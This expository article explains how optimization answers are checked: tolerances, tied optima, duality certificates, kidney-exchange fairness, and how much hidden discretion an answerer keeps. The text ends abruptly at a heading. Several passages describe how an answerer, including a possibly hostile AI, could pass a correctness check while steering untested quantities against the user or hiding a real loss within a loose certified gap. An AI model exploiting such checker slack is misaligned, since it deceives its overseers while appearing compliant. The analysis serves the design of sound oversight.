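# Approximation tolerance and tie-breaking: how much choice an optimizer keeps when its answers are checked

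## How an optimization answer is checked and what the check leaves open

Solving an optimization problem means finding the best plan among many possible ones, as measured by a single number called the objective. Freight companies use optimization to route lorries, grid operators use it to decide which power stations run, and biologists use it to predict how a cell uses its food. The objective may be a profit to maximize, but more often it is a cost to minimize, and the definitions below assume a cost. A plan is feasible if it meets all the required conditions, called constraints. The optimum is the best objective value of any feasible plan.

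In the early 1940s, the economist George Stigler posed the problem of finding the cheapest diet that gives an adult the recommended calories and nutrients for a year, choosing among 77 foods at 1939 prices. The objective is the yearly food bill and the constraints are the nutrient minimums. Stigler's own answer, described in *Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001), cost $39.93 and consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. The simplex method, a general procedure for problems of this type, later found the true optimum of $39.69, with beef liver in place of the evaporated milk. The difference of 24 cents, or 0.6%, is negligible for most purposes, but only the second diet contains meat, and whether a diet contains meat is not part of the objective or the constraints.

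Suppose Stigler had hired someone else to find the diet. The answerer is whoever or whatever proposes a plan, and may be a person, a company, a piece of software (a solver) or an AI system. The checker is the procedure that accepts or rejects the plan by fixed rules. Most checkers accept any plan within a tolerance, which is a stated distance from the optimum, usually in percent. A checker with a tolerance of 1% would accept both diets, so the answerer would decide whether the customer's diet includes liver.

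### The acceptable set and the answerer's discretion

Write X for the set of feasible plans, f(x) for the cost of plan x, z* for the optimum (taken to be positive) and ε for the tolerance. The acceptable set contains every plan that passes:

S(ε) = { x in X : f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · z* }

At ε = 0 only the optimal plans remain. If the objective is a profit, the condition becomes f(x) ≥ (1 − ε) · z*. A tolerance can also be a fixed amount of money instead of a percentage. *Extracting Alternative Solutions from Benders Decomposition* (Viens, Hart and Ferris, 2025) treats both versions as sublevel sets, meaning sets of all feasible points whose cost is at or below a chosen level. It also lists half a dozen names for the plans in such a set, including "alternative optimal solutions" and "modeling to generate alternatives", which come from research communities that seem not to read each other's work.

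A secondary quantity is anything that varies across the acceptable set and that the objective does not score, such as the amount of meat in the diet. The answerer's discretion over it is the range from its smallest to its largest value in S(ε). Measuring that range takes two more optimizations. Both keep all the original constraints and add the cost limit as a new one, but instead of minimizing cost, one minimizes the secondary quantity and the other maximizes it.

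Biologists do this routinely under the name flux variability analysis. Their models treat a cell as a network of chemical reactions and typically maximize its growth rate. The analysis requires some share of the maximum growth rate, say 90%, and finds the slowest and fastest rate at which each reaction could then run. Gudmundsson and Thiele (2010), in *Computationally efficient flux variability analysis*, did this for all 3,820 reactions in a model of human metabolism in 5.4 seconds on a desktop computer. The ranges differ greatly between reactions. In an example from *Escher-FBA*, a web tool for such models, the user holds the growth of an *E. coli* bacterium just below its maximum. One reaction in the breakdown of sugar can then run only between 15.44 and 16.68 units, while a reaction in a side pathway can run anywhere from 0, which leaves the pathway idle, to 2.64. How much choice the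 optimizer keeps therefore depends on which secondary quantity someone cares about, even when the problem and tolerance are fixed.

These calculations are fast largely because the diet and cell models are linear programs, in which the objective and every constraint use only weighted sums of the unknown quantities, and those quantities can take fractional values. If some unknowns must be whole numbers, as when a power station is either on or off, the problem is a mixed-integer program and is usually much harder to solve.

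### Two triangles

Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2026), in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, give a linear program small enough to follow by hand. The task is to choose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and make x₁ as large as possible under three constraints:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 101
x₁ ≤ 100
x₂ ≤ 100

(The paper prints the first inequality the other way round. That appears to be a slip, since x₂ could then fall without limit and the feasible points would not form the triangle that the paper describes.)

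The feasible points fill a right-angled triangle with corners at (1, 100), (100, 1) and (100, 100). The optimum is 100, and every point on the vertical edge between (100, 1) and (100, 100) attains it. These points are tied optima, which are different plans with exactly the same best value. Along that edge, x₂ takes every value from 1 to 100. If x₂ stands for something the model leaves out, such as public opinion (one of the paper's examples), its best and worst outcomes are both exactly optimal, and a checker with zero tolerance accepts either.

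Next, tilt the vertical edge slightly by replacing x₁ ≤ 100 with

99x₁ + x₂ ≤ 9901

The corner at (100, 100) moves to (99, 100) and the other two corners stay where they were. The optimum is still 100, but now only the point (100, 1) attains it. At zero tolerance, the answerer must therefore set x₂ to 1. At a tolerance of 1%, the checker accepts any feasible point with x₁ of at least 99, including (99, 100), so x₂ can again be anything from 1 to 100.

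Along the tilted edge, reducing x₁ by 0.01 raises x₂ by 0.99, so for a tolerance ε of up to 1%, the largest acceptable x₂ is 1 + 9900ε. This is 1.99 at a tolerance of 0.01% and 50.5 at 0.5%.

The tilt is smaller than the error in most real data. Viens and colleagues point out that a difference of this size can come from using a different data source or cost estimate. Whether a model has tied optima or a unique one may therefore depend on digits that nobody has measured. A unique optimum computed from estimated costs is weak evidence that the underlying problem has only one good plan. With a 1% tolerance, the tilted triangle again allows every plan that the tilt ruled out.

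### Proving that no plan does better

To apply a tolerance, the checker needs to know the optimum or have a substitute for it. The checker can easily test feasibility by putting the proposed numbers into the constraints, but this does not show whether they are optimal, as the lecture notes *LP Duality* explain. If the goal is to maximize x₁, a feasible point with x₁ = 100 shows that the optimum is at least 100, but does not rule out a feasible point with x₁ = 103.

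The answerer can supply a certificate, extra data that proves the claim, so that the checker need not solve the problem again. Solving it again would repeat the whole effort and require trust in a second solver. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes the general scheme, in which a program given an input x returns an output y and a witness w. A simple checker accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x, so the user need not trust the program or even know what it is. One of the cases behind the idea was a bug in the software library LEDA. In 1993 a researcher sent its developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a network drawn with no crossing lines, which their program had reported as impossible to draw that way. They needed some days to find the error, and they concluded that a program should supply with each answer a justification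 that its user can easily check.

On the tilted triangle the certificate is one line of addition. Reverse the signs in x₁ + x₂ ≥ 101 to get −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −101, and add it to the tilted edge:

(−x₁ − x₂) + (99x₁ + x₂) ≤ −101 + 9901
98x₁ ≤ 9800
x₁ ≤ 100

Every feasible point satisfies both original inequalities and therefore their sum, so no feasible x₁ exceeds 100. The point (100, 1) is feasible and has x₁ = 100, so it is optimal. Finding the right inequalities to add may take insight or a long computation, but confirming the result does not.

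The same trick works for linear programs in general. Weinberg (2025), in *COS 330*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, has a seller with 3 oranges, 10 bananas and 6 strawberries, who can make three kinds of smoothie that earn $5, $4 and $6 a litre. The proposed plan is 3 litres each of the first two kinds, for a profit of $27. One banana is left over, and the buyer of this advice might wonder whether some cleverer mix would use it. The proof that none would do better is to multiply the orange constraint by 5 and the strawberry constraint by 2, and to add them:

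5x₁ + 4x₂ + 7x₃ ≤ 27

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the litres of each kind. Each coefficient on the left is at least as large as the corresponding profit per litre, and the amounts cannot be negative, so the profit cannot exceed $27 either. The multipliers 5 and 2 behave like prices. At $5 an orange, $2 a strawberry and nothing for a banana, the stock is worth $27, and no smoothie earns more profit than its ingredients are worth.

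Many other sets of prices would yield a valid bound, but most of those bounds would be worse. Finding the prices that give the lowest bound is itself a linear program, the dual of the original. Weak duality is the theorem that every valid set of prices gives a true bound. By strong duality, if the original problem has a finite optimum, the best prices give a bound equal to it. Every linear program with a finite optimum therefore has a short proof of this kind, and an answerer that has solved the problem can provide the proof with the plan. Kush, in lecture slides from the University of Toronto, motivates this with the example of an inventor of a powerful solver who wants to convince customers without showing them the code.

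A feasible plan and a feasible solution of the dual can also show that the plan is optimal to within a tolerance δ. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues, 2026) defines such a pair as a δ-optimality certificate when their values differ by at most δ. The true optimum lies between the two values, so the plan's value is within δ of it. The paper's method confirms both values in exact fractions, because fast solvers use rounded numbers and rounding errors can make a false claim look true.

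Such a certificate bounds the value of the objective. On the first triangle, the constraint x₁ ≤ 100 is the whole certificate, and it proves both (100, 1) and (100, 100) optimal. Occasionally a certificate also determines the plan. In the smoothie inequality, the third smoothie has a coefficient of 7 but a profit of only $6 a litre, so every litre of it puts the total profit at least another dollar below $27. Any plan that earns the full $27 must therefore leave it out, and the remaining quantities then follow. A tolerance of 1% would still allow up to 0.27 litres of the third smoothie, but this is much less freedom than in the triangle, where the same tolerance allows the entire range of x₂.

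### Three sources of freedom

An optimizer can have a choice of answers because some are exactly tied, because the check permits some tolerance, or because nobody has managed to tighten a bound. These causes have different remedies.

Even requiring an exactly optimal answer doesn't determine which answer an optimizer returns when several are tied. Alkassar and colleagues use the example of a dating service that wants to arrange as many dates as possible among its clients. If there are three clients, and each would go out with either of the others, the maximum is one date, and a certificate can prove it. The certificate doesn't determine which client is left without a date, so the optimizer can still choose. Removing that choice requires a further rule about which of the tied plans to return.

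Whoever sets up the check chooses the tolerance, which can in principle be zero but rarely is in practice. Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, by default stops work on a mixed-integer program once it has shown that its best solution so far is within 0.01% of the best possible, and it reports that solution as optimal (Gurobi documentation, *MIPGap*). Users can set the tolerance higher or lower.

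The third source needs more care, because two different gaps are involved. The optimality gap is the distance from a plan's value to the true optimum. The checker often does not know the true optimum and has to use the best bound that someone has proved. The distance to that bound is the certified gap, which Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* gives as

|bound − value| / |value|

A valid bound can be far from the optimum. For the tilted triangle, adding the tilted edge, 50 times the reversed first constraint and 49 times x₂ ≤ 100 gives 49x₁ ≤ 9751, or x₁ ≤ 199. Measured against this bound, the optimal point (100, 1) has a certified gap of 99%, entirely because the bound is loose. Gurobi describes a milder form of this as ordinary behaviour, in which the solver sometimes finds the optimal plan early, while the certified gap is still 40%, and spends the rest of its time improving the bound.

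Suppose the optimum on the tilted triangle is 100, but the best proved bound is 102. At a fixed tolerance, this loose bound admits no extra plans and excludes some good ones. A checker that requires a certified gap of at most 1% would reject every plan, including the optimal one. The optimizer gains freedom when the checker raises the tolerance so that it can accept any answer at all. If the checker now accepts a certified gap of 3.1%, the point (99, 100) passes, with a gap of 3/99, or 3.03%. A third of that gap is real loss, since 100 was attainable, and the rest is there only because no tighter bound has been proved. Someone who has only the numbers 99 and 102 can't work out this split, so an optimizer that knows of a better plan can withhold it, and the loss will look like the result of a bound that was too hard to tighten.

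For a linear program, the checker can complete the proof by asking for better multipliers, which strong duality guarantees exist. When the variables must be whole numbers, completing the proof can take far more work.

### Why it matters who chooses

A conventional solver is not designed to favor any particular value of x₂. Viens and colleagues describe it as "arbitrarily picking" from the tied optima, and the pick depends on details such as the order in which the software visits the corners. The result may be unlucky for the user, but it is not intended to help or harm anyone.

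If the solver were replaced by an answerer that earns a dollar for every unit of x₂, it would return (100, 100) on the first triangle. An answerer that pays a dollar for every unit would return (100, 1). Both would report the same objective value and certificate, and both would pass the same check. Neither would have made a false statement, so a more rigorous audit of the arithmetic would find no errors.

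The concern also comes up in discussions of AI systems whose aims nobody can vouch for. The LessWrong post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* imagines a hostile and very capable genie whose messages reach people only through an automatic filter that tests whether they solve a stated problem. One commenter explains that the danger is a correct answer with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you", since the filter already stops wrong answers.

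Economists have studied a similar situation, called delegation, in which a principal lets a better-informed agent make a decision. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) states that discretion puts the agent's information to use but also lets the agent steer the decision toward its own interests. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) summarizes a model by the economist Bengt Holmström in which the principal fixes a set of permitted actions and the agent picks the one it likes best. Holmström found that the principal should allow more discretion the more closely the agent's preferences match its own.

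The acceptable set is a permitted set in Holmström's sense, but the discretion it gives is usually not deliberate. Holmström's principal grants discretion in exchange for the agent's knowledge. In a checked optimization, discretion usually results from the constraints and from a tolerance that someone chose to save computing time, and often nobody has measured how wide it is. Holmström's result suggests that the choice of tolerance should depend on the answerer as well as on the computing budget. On the tilted triangle, a 1% tolerance does no harm if the solver is indifferent, but an answerer with an interest in x₂ can use it to gain up to 99 units.

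## Exact ties: when several answers are equally good

A checker with zero tolerance forces the answerer to find an optimal plan, but on the first triangle x₂ can still be anything from 1 to 100, because many plans tie for the optimum. In a linear program with two unknowns, the points that share one objective value form a straight line. Maximizing the objective means sliding this line as far as it can go while still touching the feasible region. The last point of contact is usually a corner, but if the line runs parallel to an edge, the last contact can be the entire edge, and every point on it is then optimal. With three unknowns the line becomes a plane, and the last contact can be a corner, an edge or a whole side of a solid. Mathematicians call the set of all optimal points the optimal face, even when it is only an edge or a single corner.

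### Degeneracy with and without a tie

The prices in a certificate limit the size of the optimal face. *Recovering Dantzig-Wolfe Bounds by Cutting Planes* (2023) proves that if the prices form a corner of the dual problem, the dimension of the face is at most the number of unknowns minus the number of constraints with a nonzero price. If the optimal prices are unique, the dimension equals this limit. In the certificate for the first triangle, only one constraint, x₁ ≤ 100, has a nonzero price, so with two unknowns the optimal face is one-dimensional, an edge. In the certificate for the tilted triangle, two constraints have nonzero prices, so the optimal face is a single point.

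A constraint that holds exactly at the optimum but has a shadow price of zero may therefore signal a tie. At the corner (100, 100) of the first triangle, both x₁ ≤ 100 and x₂ ≤ 100 hold exactly, but the second has a shadow price of zero, so lowering x₂ does not worsen the objective. Specialists call this dual degeneracy. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, a study of the speed of the simplex method, uses the term for the tie itself, where a whole face is optimal.

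Primal degeneracy is a different condition and gives the answerer no choice of plan. Suppose we add a fourth constraint, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 200, to the first triangle. Its boundary touches the triangle only at (100, 100), and it removes nothing. Three constraints now meet at that corner, though two are enough to define it. The simplex method identifies a corner by choosing two of the constraints that meet there, so it has three descriptions of this one. It may take several steps switching between them without changing the plan.

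The two conditions are easy to confuse. On this modified triangle, let the objective be x₁ + x₂. The optimum is 200, and only (100, 100) attains it. The new constraint, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 200, proves this bound with a dual value of 1, and all the other constraints have dual values of zero. If the solver describes the corner by x₁ ≤ 100 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 200, the zero dual value on x₁ ≤ 100 means that lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by the same amount would leave the objective unchanged. But x₂ is already at its limit of 100, so there is no tie. *An improved multi-parametric programming algorithm for flux balance analysis of metabolic networks* (2018) reports that dual degeneracy at a corner is often mistaken in the literature for proof of several optima, although it is only a necessary condition.

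### Six assignments that all cost 9

Ties are also common in problems with whole-number decisions. Suppose three workers must do three jobs, one each, at these costs:

| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Worker 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Worker 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

All six ways to assign the jobs cost 9. For example, giving the workers jobs A, B and C in order costs 1 + 3 + 5, and the reverse order costs 3 + 3 + 3. Every entry is the sum of an amount for the worker (0, 1 or 2) and an amount for the job (1, 2 or 3). A complete assignment uses each worker and each job exactly once, so its cost is always (0 + 1 + 2) + (1 + 2 + 3) = 9.

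The same six numbers serve as the certificate. They are dual prices, (0, 1, 2) for the workers and (1, 2, 3) for the jobs, and a worker's price plus a job's price is never more than the cost of pairing them. No assignment can therefore cost less than the sum of all six prices, which is 9. The certificate proves that every assignment is optimal but provides no basis for choosing among them, although worker 1 might care a great deal about getting job A.

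Costs have this form whenever each worker charges a fixed fee, each job needs a fixed amount of material, and no worker is better suited to one job than to another. With n workers and n jobs, all n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) assignments are then tied for optimal, which for n = 20 is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Lowering one cost slightly removes most of these optima but leaves many. If worker 1 did job A for 0.99 instead of 1, the optimum would be 8.99, and two of the six assignments would attain it. The same change with 20 workers would leave 19!, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷.

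Rounding makes ties more likely. If 20 workers and 20 jobs have costs in whole dollars from 1 to 5, the total is one of the 81 whole numbers from 20 to 100. There are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible assignments, an average of 3 × 10¹⁶ for each total. The lowest total could still belong to only one assignment, but a unique optimum would be much more likely if the costs ran to many decimal places.

Ties also multiply when a problem splits into independent parts. Viens and colleagues point out that if two separate parts of a power network each have several tied plans, any plan for one part can go with any plan for the other. Twenty such parts with two tied plans each would give the whole network 2²⁰, or about a million, tied plans.

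### Ties between objects and ties between people

Many of these ties are harmless. A company can assign three identical lorries to three routes in six ways, but neither the company nor its customers would notice any difference. The main drawback is wasted computing time, because a solver may examine the same plan repeatedly under different labels. But if the lorries belong to three hauliers who are paid by route, the choice among the six plans determines each haulier's income. A solver cannot distinguish the two cases, because the mathematics is identical.

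The small power network in Viens and colleagues' example has a tie of the second kind. Two generators can supply the demand at the same cost. Gurobi returned a plan in which the first produces all 100 units and the second none, but the reverse is also optimal. The two plans differ in who is paid, and may also differ in pollution or fuel availability. The model also ignores losses in the lines. In a more accurate model, Gurobi's plan would not be feasible, and the second generator would have to produce something.

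*Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) describes a school with three free places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. The school wants to fill all its places, and four plans do this equally well. Three of them admit the twins and one other applicant, and the fourth admits the three applicants who are not twins. With default settings, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX always returned the fourth plan, whatever order the researchers entered the variables in, so a school that relied on either solver would never admit the twins.

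Demeulemeester and colleagues also warn about the common practice of speeding up solvers by adding constraints that exclude some of the tied optima. This is sensible when the excluded plans differ only in which of several identical lorries they use. But if they differ in which people they select, the constraints settle the tie before the search begins, and someone who reads only the result would not know there had been a tie.

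### Kidney exchange

The best-studied ties between people occur in kidney exchange. Many patients with kidney failure have a relative or friend who would donate a kidney but is medically incompatible. Exchange programs look for swaps among these patient-donor pairs, in which each pair's donor gives to another pair's patient. Most programs limit a closed cycle of swaps to two or three pairs because the operations must take place at the same time. Altruistic donors, who come without a patient, can start longer chains. Programs usually aim to maximize the number of transplants. Current programs choose a single plan, so each patient is either included or left out (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2022, *Adaptation, Comparison and Practical Implementation of Fairness Schemes in Kidney Exchange Programs*).

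A short argument shows why ties are so common when only two-way swaps are possible. Suppose a plan has the maximum number of transplants but leaves out a patient, Ann, whose pair could swap with Bob's. Bob's pair must already be in the plan, since otherwise adding the swap with Ann's would increase the total. If Bob's pair is due to swap with Carol's, replacing Carol's pair with Ann's gives another plan of the same size. So whenever a maximum plan leaves out a patient who has at least one possible swap, there is a tied plan that includes that patient and leaves out someone else.

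This no longer holds in general when three-way cycles are allowed. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, prove that including a given patient can then reduce the number of transplants by up to three. Ties remain very common all the same. Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs*, counted the maximum plans in simulated pools, with cycles and chains of at most three. These are their averages for pools based on US patient data:

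| Pool size | Maximum plans | Different sets of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 256 | 31 |
| 40 | 220,181 | 2,522 |
| 70 | 788,673 | 10,953 |

The last column matters most to patients, because many plans give kidneys to the same people and differ only in who donates to whom. In the pools of 70, there were about 72 plans for each set of patients, and the differences between them may still matter if some kidneys are a better match than others. The counts for large pools are probably too low, because the researchers could not list all the plans within 30 minutes for about half of the larger pools. Some programs, such as the Dutch one, apply further criteria in a fixed order, but when Farnadi and colleagues did something similar, an average of 42,478 plans remained tied in the pools of 70.

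Tied plans may all differ over the same few patients, so even a large number of them does not show how many patients are affected. Demeulemeester and colleagues counted the affected patients in simulated pools of the same kind. In the pools of 70, an average of 29.5 patients were in some maximum plans but not in others. Maximizing the number of transplants therefore did not determine whether about two in five patients would receive a kidney.

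Chang and colleagues drew 25 pools of 200 pairs from the records of the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, a program in the United States, and added 10 altruistic donors to each pool. They compared the plans that a solver returned over repeated runs with a lottery over the maximum plans, designed to help the patients with the lowest chances. The lottery gave a one-in-five chance to some pairs that the solver almost never selected. Both methods chose only plans with the maximum number of transplants, so the solver did not achieve any additional transplants by leaving these pairs out.

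The harm is smaller if patients who miss one round can enter the next. Chang and colleagues simulated this with a new batch of pairs every 30 days, using two-way swaps and a weighting system from US practice. The solver's own choices and the lottery each matched about 1,243 pairs in total, but waits were moderately shorter under the lottery. The average wait among matched pairs fell by about six days, from 3.71 to 3.52 rounds. The difference was larger for those who waited longest, with the 90th percentile falling by about 20 days, from 11.10 to 10.43 rounds.

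Ties also complicate research on these programs. In *Game theoretical analysis of Kidney Exchange Programs*, Carvalho and Lodi (2019) used data from the Canadian program to study how hospitals or countries would behave in a joint program. They caution against drawing conclusions from a solver's single solution, because another plan with the same number of transplants might divide them differently among the hospitals or countries.

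### What picks the winner when no rule does

If nobody has specified how to settle a tie, the result depends on how the software searches. There are two main methods for linear programs. The simplex method moves from corner to corner and stops at the first one it can prove optimal. On the first triangle, it returns (100, 1) or (100, 100), depending on its route. Interior-point methods move through the inside of the feasible region and approach the middle of the optimal face, which on this triangle is (100, 50.5). On the assignment problem, the middle of the face gives each worker a third of every job, which is useless if the jobs are indivisible. Solvers therefore usually add a final step, called crossover, to move from the middle to a corner. *Airline Crew Pairing Optimization Framework for Large Networks with Multiple Crew Bases* (2020) describes the choice of corner as random. On the triangle,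 a technical setting can therefore change x₂ from 1 to 50.5 or 100.

Most solvers use branch-and-bound for mixed-integer programs. They first solve a relaxed version of the problem, in which every unknown may take fractional values. If the result has a power station 40% on, the solver splits the problem into one case with the station on and another with it off, then repeats the process on each. It discards a case once a bound shows that it cannot beat the best plan so far. This includes cases that could only equal that plan, so among tied optima the solver normally returns the first one it finds.

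Which of the tied answers the solver finds first can depend on minor details. The relaxed problem may itself have tied optima, and *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender, 2026) explains that these can have different fractional values and so lead to different splits. Several unknowns may also be equally promising to split on. Solvers settle such internal ties by the order of the rows and columns in the input, or by pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. A new software version or a different type of computer may also change the search path. If several processor threads share the search, the order in which they finish may change it too, unless the software enforces a fixed order.

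The effect on computing time can be very large. In an example from *When Solvers Get Moody* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026), changing only the seed moved the number of cases examined from 2,837 to 3,794,640. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) reports a milder case, in which the solver SCIP received one problem with its constraints in five different orders. It examined between 4,154 and 18,032 cases, and the slowest run took 4.5 times as long as the fastest. In *Mixed-integer programming formulations for the quadratic bin packing problem* (2026), Gurobi solved 400 problems to proved optimality under at least one of the five seeds tested, but 24 of those were not solved under all five.

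These figures measure the length of the search and do not show which plan it returned. A different search path can lead to a different tied optimum, but does not always do so. Farnadi and colleagues changed the solver's seed to try to get different kidney plans, but got the same plan each time. In the school example, changing the order of the variables had no effect either. Chang and colleagues did see variation between runs of their solver, but not enough to give every patient a realistic chance.

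The evidence is also mixed on whether deliberate shuffling helps. Chang and colleagues found that randomly reordering the variables and constraints spread patients' chances almost as well as their lottery. Demeulemeester and colleagues reordered the variables in their pools of 70 and found that, in almost all of them, the lowest chance of any patient was less than 5% of what the best lottery could achieve. The two studies used different pools and problem formulations, and they measured different things. Shuffling may improve most patients' chances and still leave a few with almost none.

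Demeulemeester and colleagues, citing the documentation of Gurobi and CPLEX, note that both are deterministic, so the same input and settings normally give the same answer. This helps an auditor reproduce a result. It also means that any disadvantage the software gives someone in the twins' position recurs every time, even though nobody chose it.

### Testing whether an optimum is unique

To find out how much a tie matters, a user can minimize and then maximize the secondary quantity while holding the objective exactly at its optimum. This measures the answerer's discretion at zero tolerance. If the minimum and maximum are equal, the quantity is the same in every optimal plan, even if the plans differ in other ways. If they are equal for every unknown in the problem, as on the tilted triangle, the optimum is unique.

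A linear program also allows a shorter proof of uniqueness, which the answerer can supply. *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025) shows that a corner is the only optimum if and only if there are valid dual prices that are positive for every constraint that holds with equality at that corner and zero for all the others. This is because every optimal plan must meet each positively priced constraint with equality, and only one point can meet them all that way. On the tilted triangle, the two inequalities in the certificate are the only ones that hold with equality at (100, 1), so the line of addition that proved this point optimal also proves it unique. On the triangle with the extra constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 200, a price of ½ on each of the three constraints that meet at (100, 100) proves that point unique, but the certificate with a single price of 1 does not.

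For yes-or-no decisions about people, Demeulemeester and colleagues give a test that needs at most n + 1 optimizations for n people. It starts from any optimal plan. For each person, the user adds a constraint that reverses the plan's decision and solves the problem again. If the optimal value is unchanged, the person is in some optimal plans but not in others. If it gets worse, or no feasible plan remains, the original decision holds in every optimal plan.

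In the school example, the initial plan admits the three individual applicants. Requiring the twins to be admitted still fills all three places, for instance with the twins and the first individual applicant. Comparing this plan with the initial one shows that the twins and the other two applicants are in some optimal plans but not others. A further optimization that excludes the first applicant also fills the school, so the same is true of that applicant. In the kidney pools of 70, the complete test took about one second on average, compared with 0.03 seconds to find a single plan.

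Proving that a tie exists is much easier than proving that there is none. A second plan with the same objective value proves a tie, and a checker can confirm it almost at once. Ruling out ties in an integer program requires proving, for each decision, that reversing it makes the optimum worse, and each proof may be as hard as the original one. Counting the tied optima is harder still. Even for two-way kidney swaps, where finding one maximum plan is easy, Farnadi and colleagues note that listing all of them belongs to a class of counting problems for which no fast method is known.

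The test also requires more precision than solvers normally provide. At Gurobi's default tolerance of 0.01%, two plans can appear equally good when one is slightly worse. This makes no difference for transplants, because a plan with 49 transplants instead of 50 is 2% worse, far more than the tolerance. On a power system's bill of $10 million, however, 0.01% is $1,000, and plans that differ by less than this can appear tied.

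## How the set of acceptable answers grows with the tolerance

Even when the optimum is unique, a small tolerance can make an enormous number of plans acceptable. But that number is a poor measure of how much choice the optimizer has, because a tiny share of the feasible plans can cover the full range of a secondary quantity.

### Volume and width near a corner

On the tilted triangle, a tolerance of 1% lets x₂ take any value in its feasible range, yet the acceptable set is only a thin triangle with corners (100, 1), (99, 2) and (99, 100). Its area is 49, about 1% of the feasible triangle's 4,851. Cutting the tolerance to 0.1% divides the area by 100 but the range of x₂ by only 10.

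The same happens in any number of dimensions. At a simple corner in n dimensions, exactly n constraints meet and n edges lead away. If the optimum is unique, the cost rises along each edge in proportion to the distance from the corner. Halving a small tolerance ε therefore halves the acceptable length of every edge, and the acceptable set keeps its shape at half the size. Its width is proportional to ε and its volume to εⁿ. If a whole face of dimension k is optimal, the set shrinks only in the other n − k directions. Its volume is then proportional to εⁿ⁻ᵏ, and any quantity that varies along the face still varies among the acceptable answers, even at zero tolerance.

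Suppose an optimizer must choose ten quantities, each between 1 and 2, to minimize their sum. The optimum is 10, with every quantity at 1. A tolerance of 10% allows sums up to 11, and only one part in 3,628,800 of the feasible volume meets that limit. Any single quantity can still take any value in its range, because the optimizer can raise it as far as 2 if the other nine stay at 1. At a tolerance of 1%, the acceptable share of the volume falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, but any single quantity can still vary over a tenth of its range.

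Random sampling would therefore falsely reassure an auditor. At the 10% tolerance, the first quantity exceeds 1.5 in only one of every 1,024 acceptable plans drawn at random, but an answerer selecting for a large value would choose a plan in which it is 2.

### Why the first part of the tolerance matters most

In a convex problem, such as any linear program, a weighted average of two feasible plans is also feasible and costs no more than the same weighted average of their costs. Let g be a secondary quantity that is a weighted sum of the unknowns, such as the kilograms of meat in a diet, and let G(ε) be its largest value at tolerance ε.

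Suppose plan x attains G(a) at tolerance a, and plan y attains G(b) at tolerance b. Mix them in the proportions 1 − t and t, where t is between 0 and 1. The mixed plan is feasible, and its cost satisfies

f((1 − t)x + ty) ≤ (1 − t)f(x) + t f(y) ≤ (1 + (1 − t)a + tb) · z*

The checker must therefore accept the mixed plan at the tolerance (1 − t)a + tb. The plan's secondary quantity is (1 − t)G(a) + tG(b), and the largest acceptable value can only be equal or higher:

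G((1 − t)a + tb) ≥ (1 − t)G(a) + tG(b)

This inequality is the definition of a concave function, whose slope never increases. The smallest acceptable value satisfies the reverse inequality, so the difference between the largest and smallest values is also concave. Each further unit of tolerance therefore adds no more discretion than the one before. On the tilted triangle, the first percentage point of tolerance adds 99 units of x₂ and the second adds none.

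The inequality also limits what a checker can gain by being stricter, because halving the tolerance removes at most half of the discretion. If an answerer can raise a quantity by 50 units above its highest optimal value at a tolerance of 5%, it can still raise that quantity by at least 10 units at 1%.

With a curved objective, the first small amount of tolerance can widen the range of acceptable answers more than later increases of the same size. If the goal is to minimize 100 + x², a tolerance of 1% allows x to lie between −1 and 1. A tolerance of 0.01% is a hundred times stricter but still allows −0.1 to 0.1, a tenth of the range.

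The proof fails for whole-number decisions because the average of two whole-number plans may not be a whole-number plan. Suppose a factory can be built in one of two towns, and the second town is 2% more expensive. The answerer must choose the first town if the tolerance is below 2%, and can choose either town otherwise.

### A thousand independent choices

Jumps like this become small when a plan consists of many small decisions. Suppose a company places 1,000 separate orders. For each one, the cheapest supplier charges $10 and the only alternative charges $11, so the optimum is $10,000. The number of answers with exactly k alternatives is the number of ways to choose k orders out of 1,000. Adding these up for every k that the tolerance allows gives the size of the acceptable set:

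| Tolerance | Extra cost allowed | Orders that can change | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 0.1% | $10 | 10 | about 2.7 × 10²³ |
| 1% | $100 | 100 | about 10¹⁴⁰ |

Even at a tolerance of 1%, the checker rejects almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible answers and accepts only about 10¹⁴⁰. The accepted answers are also very similar, since each agrees with the optimum on at least 900 orders. But if one rival firm is the alternative supplier for every order, the answerer can give it up to 10% of the orders.

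Real price differences vary, which gives the answerer more room. Keep the average difference at $1, but spread the differences evenly between $0 and $2. An answerer that wants to change as many orders as possible starts with the alternatives that cost almost nothing extra. Changing the cheapest fraction δ of the orders then costs an average of δ dollars for each changed order. The total is 1,000δ² dollars, so as a share of the optimum

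ε = δ²/10

A tolerance of 1% now allows 316 changed orders instead of 100, and a tolerance of 0.01% allows about 32 instead of one. *Dynamic Programming Optimization over Random Data* (Aldous, Bordenave and Lelarge, 2007) covers a general version of this example. The excess cost grows with the square of δ whenever the density of differences near zero is finite and positive, that is, when some alternatives cost only slightly more than the first choice but no large group costs exactly the same.

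### How much of an answer can change

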